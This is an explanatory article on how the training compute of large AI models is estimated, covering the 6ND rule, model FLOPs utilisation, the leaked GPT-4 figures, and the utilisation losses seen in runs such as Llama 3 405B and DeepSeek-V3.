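# The compute needed to train a GPT-4-scale model on text, images, audio and video

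## What do training compute and utilisation measure?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to fit an AI model to its data. Researchers use it to compare models built years apart on different machines, forecasters extrapolate its growth, and the European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers seldom publish the number, and OpenAI did not publish it for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates. Training one model on images, audio and video as well as text changes the total, because each kind of data adds input and often requires its own model components.

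### Operations, parameters and tokens

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) used for AI, has a theoretical peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and its successor, the H100, reaches about 989 trillion, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. At peak speed, an H100 does about three times as much arithmetic in an hour as an A100, so GPU-hours on different chips can be compared only after they are converted into FLOP.

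A neural network stores what it has learned in parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that it multiplies its inputs by. Developers split text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and can also treat patches of an image or short slices of a recording as tokens. During pretraining, the first and usually most expensive phase of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token across trillions of tokens. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the prediction error.

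A dense network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so only a fraction of its parameters are in use, or active, for a given token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, has 256 experts and 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion (under 5%) are active.

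### The 6ND rule

Most estimates start from an approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a token passes forward through the network, the network multiplies each active parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. These are two operations per parameter, so a forward pass with N active parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

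Training also needs a backward pass, which traces the error in the prediction back through the layers. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, explains why this costs twice as much. In every layer the software has to work out how the error depends on the layer's weights, in order to correct them, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, in order to continue to the layer below. Each calculation takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the two together cost 4N. The correction of the weights happens once per batch of many tokens and adds almost nothing. Forward and backward passes together come to 6N per token, and for D training tokens:

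**Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

For Beam, with 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, the rule gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 7.2 × 10²⁵, which is 21 times too high. Estimates can also differ because some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves every figure.

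The rule is an approximation that omits several things, including attention, the step in which the network relates each token to the others in its input. The compute that attention needs for each token grows with the length of the input, while 6N stays fixed. Kaplan and colleagues judged the omission harmless as long as the network's width (how many numbers represent each token) is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, which offer 6ND as one way for developers to estimate their compute, restate this condition with the parameter count in place of the width. Practically any language model would meet that version, even with inputs long enough for attention to add substantial compute.

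The rule's error is small for text at ordinary lengths. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the rule with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

Studies also differ on which parameters to count in N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers by lookup, with almost no arithmetic. The later Chinchilla study counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes. The choice hardly matters for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. But researchers fit most of their scaling formulas on small models, where it can bias the results, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also points out.

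Two further exceptions matter for images and sound. Convolutional networks, which are common in image processing, apply the same parameters at many positions in a picture, so they do more arithmetic than their parameter count suggests. Developers also sometimes freeze part of a network while they train the rest. According to Erben and colleagues, a frozen parameter requires four operations per token instead of six, because training doesn't have to calculate how to adjust it.

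Finally, D usually counts only pretraining tokens. After pretraining, Reflection spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good attempts. This ran on about 10,500 chips and took about 7 million GPU-hours, which are not included in the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP above.

### From chips and hours to operations

An outsider who does not know N and D can start from the hardware instead:

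**Training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation**

Utilisation is necessary because no large run reaches the speed on the chip's data sheet. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, which goes back to a 2022 paper from Google on its language model PaLM. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the definition for one chip. For a whole cluster it becomes:

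**MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)**

The numerator of MFU counts the operations that the model requires, which can be fewer than the chips perform. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again when the backward pass needs them. This recomputation keeps the chips busy without raising MFU. The "GPU utilisation" shown by monitoring tools is a different measure, and it can stay high while MFU falls because the chip is waiting for data from memory.

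MFU is measured against a chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak, so a run at 40% of the 16-bit peak would be at 20% of the 8-bit peak at the same speed. An MFU figure therefore means little without knowing which peak was used. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses the 16-bit peak for every chip in its comparisons. For FLOP totals, Epoch AI and the European Commission both count each operation as one, whatever its precision.

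If MFU is measured from the run itself, the hardware formula and the operation count must give the same total. Substituting the definition of MFU into the hardware formula cancels the number of chips and their peak speed, leaving tokens per second × seconds × FLOP per token. Tokens per second times seconds is D, and FLOP per token is 6N, so the result is 6ND, which is the operation count.

The two methods give different estimates when someone has to guess an input. Outsiders rarely know a closed model's MFU, so they borrow a value from similar runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%, and using 50% instead of 30% raises the estimate by two thirds. Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for each, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard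 deviation of 0.68. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because that needs no assumption about utilisation, but it often cannot do so for closed models, because developers are more secretive about architecture and dataset size than about the size of their clusters.

### ImageGPT by both routes

In 2020 OpenAI trained Image GPT, a family of models that predict pictures pixel by pixel in the way a language model predicts text. Epoch AI uses the version called iGPT-L to illustrate the hardware method. OpenAI's *Image GPT*, the announcement of the work, puts its training at roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being the Nvidia chip before the A100. The announcement gives neither the number format nor the utilisation. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and an MFU of 30%:

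2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The training compute can be checked using the technical paper, *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, in which Chen, Radford and colleagues report that iGPT-L has 1.362 billion parameters and was trained for a million steps of 128 images each. For one version, they shrank each image to 32 × 32 pixels and reduced its colours to a palette of 512, so that each pixel became one token and each image 1,024 tokens. This makes D 131 billion tokens and 6ND 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Another version used images of 48 × 48 pixels, or 2,304 tokens, and the same calculation gives 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI does not specify which version took 2,500 V100-days.

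| Route | Input | Training compute (FLOP) | MFU against the 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2,500 V100-days | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 30% (assumed) |
| Operation count | 32 × 32 pixels | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4% (implied) |
| Operation count | 48 × 48 pixels | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 9% (implied) |

The hardware estimate is 3.4 times one operation count and 7.6 times the other. Including attention, which 6ND omits, would raise the counts by a quarter at most. The number format is a more likely explanation. Epoch AI notes, about another model that ran on a V100, that unreported precision or unreported use of the chip's specialised matrix circuits can shift an estimate by a factor of four. Dividing 8.1 × 10²¹ by four gives 2.0 × 10²¹, which is between the two counts.

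The chip-day figure may also be imprecise. Chen and colleagues tried several learning rates one after another, and the total may include more than one attempt. They also mention 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, so "V100-days" could be a conversion from other hardware. OpenAI published nothing that resolves either question. The operation count is more trustworthy here because its inputs come directly from the paper.

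Epoch AI's error bands are wide enough to cover an error of this size. It allows a factor of three either way when only utilisation is guessed, and a factor of ten when something like the number format is also unknown. It uses its widest band, a factor of about 31, for models such as GPT-4, where even the hardware and training time come from secondhand reports.

### Why forecasters count operations

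People outside the company can estimate a model's training compute, unlike most other facts about the model. Developers can calculate compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can roughly check a declared figure without seeing the model or its data. Erben and colleagues give these as reasons to base regulation on compute, along with its link to cost and capability.

Scaling laws link training compute to capability. They are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) from its size, data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss scales as compute to the power of about −0.05, provided that model size and data grow in suitable proportion, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The relationship is smooth enough to use in planning a training run. However, Erben and colleagues conclude that compute predicts performance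 averaged over many tasks far better than performance on any single task.

What counts as training compute is partly a matter of convention. Under the European Commission's guidelines for checking a model against the 10²⁵ threshold, a developer who generates 100 private synthetic training samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The guidelines exclude failed experiments, safety evaluations and recomputation. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the total compute used to develop a model, including failures, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

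FLOP do not convert into money at a fixed rate. For four large language models, Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff made up 29–49% of the development cost and energy 2–6%. The cost of the chips also depends on the accounting method. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high as those based on the value the hardware lost during the run, and buying the hardware costs ten to a hundred times as much as that lost value.

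Models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ in ability. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after further training on well-chosen data, which used about 2% of the original compute. OpenAI reports that iGPT-L, a version of Image GPT, needed its 2,500 V100-days to learn image features about as good as those that MoCo, a method designed for images, could learn in roughly 70.

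## How much compute did GPT-4 take, and how is that known?

The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over half the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI has never confirmed it. The estimate comes from a leak in July 2023, and so do most of the figures people use to check it.

### Where the figure comes from

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and dataset from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. The report does include charts with compute on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI used to show that it could predict GPT-4's results from much smaller models. It predicted the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth.

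OpenAI scaled the compute axis of its loss chart so that GPT-4 equals 1. The formula it fitted to the losses is L = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss and C the compute. Changing the unit of C changes only the constant a, so the curve fits equally well whether GPT-4 took 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who knew the absolute compute of one of the smaller models on the chart could work out GPT-4's, but OpenAI withheld those figures too.

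The numbers appeared on 10 July 2023, four months after the model's release, in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article by Patel and Wong (2023) for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", but the free part of the article names none of them and stops before the figures, which only subscribers can read. A day later a Twitter user posted a thread of detailed figures on the same topics and then deleted it. Thompson (2023), who tracks AI models on the website LifeArchitect, kept a copy.

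The copy is therefore a relay of a relay. It also mixes the leaked claims with commentary, such as a guess that OpenAI had collected college textbooks by hand. On the main number the thread seems to have been faithful to SemiAnalysis, because the firm later published the same total in the open, in Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*. These are the figures in the thread that bear on training compute:

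| Quantity | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion |
| Experts | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each; 2 process each token |
| Shared attention parameters | about 55 billion |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion |
| Training tokens | about 13 trillion, including repeats |
| Hardware | about 25,000 A100s |
| Duration | 90 to 100 days |
| MFU | about 32% to 36% |
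| Training compute | about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cost | about $63 million at $1 per A100-hour |

According to the thread, OpenAI trained on its text data twice and its code four times. A compute estimate should count the repeats because the network does as much arithmetic on a token the second time as the first. The total covers only the text run, not the later vision training that the thread also describes.

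### Do the numbers fit together?

Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters plus 55 billion shared parameters make 1.83 trillion. Two experts plus the shared parameters make 277 billion, which the thread rounds to 280 billion. The 6ND rule then gives:

6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² = 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With 277 billion in place of 280 billion the result is 2.16 × 10²⁵, within 1% of the leaked total. The hardware route needs the peak speed of the cluster, which for 25,000 A100s is 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Taking the low ends of the leaked duration and MFU together, and then the high ends:

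7.8 × 10¹⁸ × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.32 = 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

7.8 × 10¹⁸ × 100 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.36 = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two routes agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever compiled the leaked figures probably calculated the MFU from the other numbers. Dividing 2.18 × 10²⁵ by the number of operations the cluster could have done at peak speed gives 36.0% for a 90-day run and 32.4% for a 100-day run, which are the two ends of the leaked MFU range. A utilisation that OpenAI's engineers had measured would be unlikely to match both. If the MFU was calculated this way, the hardware route will give the same operation count even if the leaked figures are wrong.

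Even if the MFU had been measured, all the figures would still come from the same source, so they could be consistent with each other and still be wrong. A model with 140 billion active parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens would give the same total compute, as would a cluster half the size running for twice as long. The check can catch a misplaced digit in one of the inputs, but not a source's mistake about the whole run.

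Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis later kept the total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the training time of 90 to 100 days, but put the cluster at about 20,000 A100s, with a combined peak of 6.28 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Those figures imply an MFU of 40% to 44%. Either SemiAnalysis had revised its chip count or the thread had relayed it wrongly. In both cases, the total evidently comes from the parameter and token counts, and the MFU is whatever value makes the chip count and training time match that total.

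The leaked hardware figures make sense only if GPT-4 is a mixture of experts. Training a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters on 13 trillion tokens would have required 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have taken 25,000 A100s at 35% utilization more than a year and a half.

Patel and Wong have a separate argument for the leak's account of GPT-4's architecture, which draws on what any customer could observe. To write each new token, the chips must read every parameter in use from memory. They calculate that even a server with eight H100s lacks the memory bandwidth to run a dense trillion-parameter model at the speed of a fast reader. Yet OpenAI was selling GPT-4's output at reading speed, on older A100s, for $0.06 per thousand tokens. This supports the leak's account, although a dense model much smaller than a trillion parameters would also explain the speed.

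### Mistakes in the thread

The thread's figure of about 560 TFLOP (trillion operations) for generating one token is a thousand times too high. Two operations for each of 280 billion active parameters make 560 billion operations, or 0.56 TFLOP. The thread's figure for a dense model, 3,700 TFLOP per token, has the same error and should be about 3.7. A training estimate based on the 560 TFLOP figure would come to about 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

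The cost is also slightly off. At $1 per A100-hour, running 25,000 chips for the stated 90 to 100 days would cost $54 million to $60 million. The stated $63 million would cover 105 days. The gap could come from rounding or from the run using slightly more than 25,000 chips.

A larger problem is the claim that 8,192 H100s could repeat the job in about 55 days, for $21.5 million at $2 an hour. The price matches the GPU-hours. But at their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, those chips could perform at most 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 55 days, so the run would need an MFU of 56%. Patel and Nishball report that AI labs were getting at most 40% from H100s on trillion-parameter runs in 16-bit arithmetic, which would stretch the job to 77 days. In 8-bit arithmetic the peak is twice as high, so the run would need only 28%, less than the 35% they report for that format. The thread does not specify the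 format. Someone who accepted the 55 days and assumed 40% of the 16-bit peak would estimate GPT-4's compute at only 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

None of these mistakes affects the figure of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which follows from the parameter and token counts. They are a reason to recalculate the thread's other derived figures before using them.

### Evidence from outside the leak

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the best-placed person to have spoken on the record. At an MIT event in April 2023, three months before the leak, someone asked him whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. He answered that it had cost more, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, which relies on a report in Wired. Altman did not elaborate, so "cost" might include salaries, failed runs or equipment purchases.

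The remark is compatible with the leak. At $2 per A100-hour instead of $1, the leaked run would cost about $120 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments and failures multiply the total compute by 1.2 to 4, which would bring the cost to between $76 million and $252 million even at $1. The remark sets no upper limit, but it counts against a much smaller run. A tenth of the leaked compute would cost about $6 million at the thread's price, and OpenAI would have needed to spend fifteen times as much on everything else to pass $100 million.

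In a keynote on 18 March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters and took 30, 40 or 50 billion quadrillion operations to train, according to the transcript Rex 五四三 published in *黃仁勳講稿|2024 GTC*. That is 3 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.4 to 2.3 times the leaked total. Nvidia made the chips, so Huang may well have known how OpenAI used them. Press coverage, such as ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC*, reported only the lowest compute figure.

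Huang told the audience to multiply the parameters by the tokens, a rough method that leaves out the factor of 6 and counts inactive parameters. The two errors nearly cancel for this model because slightly under a sixth of its parameters are active. With the leaked token count, his multiplication gives 2.3 × 10²⁵. Reaching 3 × 10²⁵ would take about 17 trillion tokens, but he said only "several trillion".

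Later in the speech, Huang said that training a GPT model of that size had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 chips of the A100's generation. At the leaked MFU, this comes to between 1.9 and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He added that 8,000 H100s could do it in 90 days. *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog* (Smith and Bonshor, 2024) also recorded this figure. Reaching the leaked total in that time would need an MFU of 35% in 16-bit arithmetic, so Huang's 90 days is easier to believe than the thread's 55.

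It is hard to tell how much of this Huang knew independently. His parameter count and chip count match figures that had been public for eight months, and his use of "apparently" suggests that he was repeating something he had heard. He was also selling new chips, and his figures for them changed. In March he said the training would take 2,000 of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips 90 days, or 180,000 chip-days. In June, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Blackwell can train GPT-4 in 10 days*, he said it would take 10,000 chips ten days, or 100,000 chip-days. Still, Huang's company supplies OpenAI, and he twice publicly used the leaked model size as his example. That is some evidence that the leak was not badly wrong, but it doesn't establish whether the total was 2 or 3 × 10²⁵.

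Reports of the model's size range from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters, according to *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). The lower figure comes from the news site Semafor, which reported it in March 2023 after speaking to eight people familiar with OpenAI's history. A rumour in June 2023 described eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. This is almost the same total as in the leak, but the design is different. If two of those experts processed each token, as in the leak, at least 440 billion parameters would be active and the compute would rise to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Agreement on the total number of parameters therefore does little to confirm the compute.

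The cluster that Microsoft built for OpenAI reportedly had tens of thousands of A100s. An investment bank's research note gave the figure of 25,000 before the leak. Soon after GPT-4's release, forum users took that figure, assumed 90 days of training at a generous 50% utilisation, and estimated about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SemiAnalysis may have confirmed the 25,000 through its own sources, or those sources may have read the same note.

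A cluster of only 10,000 A100s, which many people believe OpenAI used, would have needed more than six months at 40% utilisation to do the leaked amount of work. OpenAI said it spent eight months on safety work before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, so the main training must have ended around August 2022. Thompson says training started in May 2022, which would leave too little time for a cluster that small, but he gives no source for that date.

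### How wide should the range be?

The table below starts from the leaked values, using the middle of each range, and varies the disputed inputs. The 16 trillion token figure is Thompson's own estimate, which he lists alongside the leak.

| Assumptions | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| **Operation count:** 280 billion active parameters, 13 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
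| 440 billion active parameters | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| **Hardware:** 25,000 A100s, 95 days, 34% MFU | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 20,000 A100s | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 A100s | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 A100s, 180 days, 40% MFU | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% MFU | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 150 days | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 150 days and 50% MFU | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |

All but one of these results lie between 10²⁵ and about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They depend most on the number of chips and the length of the run. Utilisation matters less because in large runs it is seldom far from the 30–50% that Epoch AI treats as typical.

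Epoch AI allows for much more error. It has three error bands, "Confident", "Likely" and "Speculative", and treats each as a 90% confidence interval. GPT-4 is in the widest, "Speculative", which extends by a factor of about 31 in either direction. For the estimate of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the range is 7 × 10²³ to 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Neither end of that interval is plausible. A cluster of 25,000 A100s at 35% utilisation would have needed more than seven years to reach 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Nvidia released the A100 only in 2020. Ten times as many chips would still have needed nine months, and no report describes a cluster near that size.

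At the low end, 7 × 10²³ FLOP would have cost about $2 million at the thread's price, far below the $100 million or more that Altman gave. It is also less than a third of the compute Google used for PaLM, roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 26% for PaLM. Better data and a more efficient architecture can explain part of that lead, but hardly all of it if GPT-4 used less than a third of PaLM's compute.

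Epoch AI does not apply the full interval in its own work either. Its survey of models above 10²⁵ FLOP lists the original GPT-4 among those known to exceed that level, although an error of little more than a factor of two would put it below. The mismatch probably arises because the labels are coarse. An estimate that might be wrong by slightly more than a factor of ten has to be placed in the widest category. The label also describes the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so it is a poor guide to the uncertainty in any one of them.

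The evidence suggests that training GPT-4 took about 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with 2 × 10²⁵ as the best single estimate. Even if the leaked parameter and token counts are wrong, limits on cost, chips and time would keep the total near this range, and those limits come at least partly from other sources. The bottom of the range is also the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. If OpenAI used 10,000 A100s for only 95 days, GPT-4 took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below that threshold.

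## What share of its hardware's peak speed does a large training run reach?

Most large text training runs with published figures have reached between 20% and 45% of their chips' peak 16-bit speed. Memory traffic, communication between chips, idle time and hardware failures account for the shortfall, in proportions that vary from run to run.

### Memory and communication

A GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its memory. Multiplying two large matrices uses each fetched number many times, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. Other steps, such as rescaling a layer's outputs, do only a few operations on each number, so the circuits are idle most of the time. A 2021 study of BERT, an early language model from Google, found that matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of training operations but only 61% of the running time (cited in Nvidia, 2026). Even if the multiplications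 had run at the chip's peak speed during that time, MFU could not have passed about 61%.

*Day 1｜GPU 很忙？* (黃, 2026), a blog post on GPU efficiency, puts the practical ceiling for matrix multiplication alone at 70–80% of peak speed. Developers recover some of the time lost to memory by fusing several small steps into one, so that data moves to and from memory fewer times.

A model with hundreds of billions of parameters doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide the work among many. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) describes how Meta did this in four ways at once for the dense model Llama 3.1 405B. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. Context parallelism splits a long input, and data parallelism gives each group of chips its own part of the batch.

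Each of these makes the chips exchange data. The training software tries to run the exchange during other calculations, but that is impossible when the next calculation needs the result. Tensor parallelism has this problem, which is why Meta kept it to small groups of chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that sharing out the weights and their corrections adds about 10–15% overhead at 64 GPUs. According to the same guide, scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower because the network becomes congested.

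Hidden communication can still slow training, since it often uses the same processors as the arithmetic. While training Beam, Reflection found that one rescaling routine occupied so much of each chip that the communication programs stalled. Replacing the routine cut the time per training step by 10%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

### Pipeline bubbles

Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers into p stages, each on its own chips. If a whole batch moved through together, only one stage would be working at any moment, so the software splits the batch into m micro-batches. The first stage starts on the second micro-batch while the second stage processes the first.

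Each stage is still idle for part of the batch, and engineers call this idle time a bubble. At the start, the last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch has passed through the p − 1 stages before it. At the end, the first stage waits for the last backward pass to come back through the stages after it. Per batch, every stage works for m units of time and is idle for p − 1, where a unit is the time one stage needs for one micro-batch, forward and backward.

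Developers can shrink the bubble by giving each chip several separate blocks of layers, known as virtual stages, instead of one large block. A micro-batch then reaches the next chip sooner. With v blocks per chip, the formula that Chu and colleagues use is:

**Idle time ÷ compute time = (p − 1) ÷ (m × v)**

With three stages, six micro-batches and one block per chip, the ratio is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%, and the chips are idle for a quarter of the total time. With two blocks per chip, the ratio falls to 17% and the idle share to 14%. However, the chips communicate more frequently, because each micro-batch passes between them twice as often.

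More micro-batches also help, but engineers can't add them freely. The total batch size affects how well the model learns, so they usually fix it first. If they then add chips to finish sooner, each pipeline gets a smaller part of the batch and fewer micro-batches to fill it.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that MFU in mixture-of-experts models with 700 million to 18 billion parameters varied by a factor of up to 3.1, depending on how the work was divided. The number of micro-batches per pipeline stage explained almost all of the difference. Speed fell sharply when that number was close to one, and increasing it beyond about four brought no further improvement.

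### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models require additional communication between chips. Their experts are on different chips, so at each expert layer the software must send every token to its chosen experts and then collect the results. If too many tokens go to one expert, the other chips sit idle until it finishes.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes this problem in unusual detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model, which has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Sending tokens between servers took about as long as the computation, so doing one after the other would have cut the speed by about half.

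DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so that one computes while the other communicates. DualPipe also shortens the bubble. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, DeepSeek's formulas imply that the bubble in a 16-stage pipeline is less than a third as long as with the standard schedule. But the chips have to hold two copies of the parameters.

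DeepSeek also routed each token to at most four servers. Each token goes to eight specialised experts, which could otherwise be on eight different servers. With the limit, a token crosses the slow network between servers at most four times and then travels over the faster links inside them. Communication still occupied up to 20 of the processing blocks on each chip during training, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

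### Recomputation and failures

If the software saves memory by recomputing the whole forward pass, each token takes 8N operations instead of 6N. Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) includes the repeated operations but MFU doesn't, so a run with an MFU of 45% would have an HFU of 60%. An outsider who mistook that HFU for an MFU would overestimate the training compute by a third. Meta avoided recomputation for Llama 3 at its normal input length, and Reflection avoided it throughout Beam's pretraining.

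Because the chips work in step, one broken GPU can stop thousands of others. The job then restarts from the last saved copy of the model, losing the work done since. Developers usually measure MFU only while training is running, which leaves out the time lost to failures. Reflection tracks that loss separately through goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that remain in the final model. A run can have a high MFU and poor goodput, or the reverse, so an estimator needs the product of the two to convert chips and calendar days into operations.

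### Llama 3 405B

Meta's figures, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), are among the most complete for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The company trained the model on 8,192 H100s and later on 16,384:

| Chips | Input length (tokens) | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | MFU, 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

Doubling the number of chips reduced the speed per chip by 7%. Meta attributes this to keeping the batch size at 16 million tokens, which gave each pipeline 16 sequences per batch instead of 32. The bubble formula gives a similar slowdown, about 5%, if each sequence was one micro-batch and each chip held eight virtual stages of about one layer. The bubble in Meta's 16-stage pipeline would then have grown from 6% to 12% of compute time.

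During 54 days of the run, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned. The other 419 came about once every three hours, and Meta traced 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automated recovery handled all but three, and Meta says effective training time stayed above 90%. If it was exactly 90%, the MFU figures above correspond to 34–39% of peak speed over the whole elapsed time.

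A single slow GPU could also hold back thousands of others while appearing to work normally. Throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because the midday heat slowed the chips.

The total is easy to check. aniketmi, in *the llama 3 herd of models*, a blog summary of Meta's paper, gives the number of training tokens as 15.6 trillion:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the budget Meta states. At 400 trillion FLOP/s each, 16,384 chips would need 67 days to do that much work without stopping, or 75 days if they were productive 90% of the time. Any time Meta spent using only half the chips would have made the real run longer.

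### DeepSeek-V3 and the precision trap

DeepSeek didn't report an MFU, but it disclosed enough to calculate one. Pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds) = 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip

The H800 differs from the H100 in its chip-to-chip links and 64-bit arithmetic, so the H100's 16-bit and 8-bit peaks apply to it. Nvidia lists those peaks as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. DeepSeek-V3's training therefore ran at 35% of the 16-bit peak and 17% of the 8-bit peak.

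Neither percentage is exactly right. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in 8 bits but kept attention and several other parts in higher precision. The 6ND rule also leaves out attention and an extra module trained to predict a second token ahead, so the chips ran somewhat faster than 343 trillion FLOP/s. But the GPU-hours may leave out some downtime. They equal exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours DeepSeek gives per trillion tokens, which suggests that the company multiplied a typical rate by the token count.

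An estimator can easily apply the right percentage to the wrong peak. DeepSeek-V3 used 8-bit arithmetic, but assuming a typical MFU of 40% of the 8-bit peak gives an estimate of 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.3 times the operation count. Using the 16-bit peak with the same 40% gives 3.8 × 10²⁴, which is 15% too high. Most published MFU figures come from 16-bit runs or use the 16-bit peak, so the 16-bit peak is the safer choice when the MFU is taken from another run.

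*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares the speed of 4-bit training with the chip's 16-bit peak and notes that the resulting MFU can exceed 100%.

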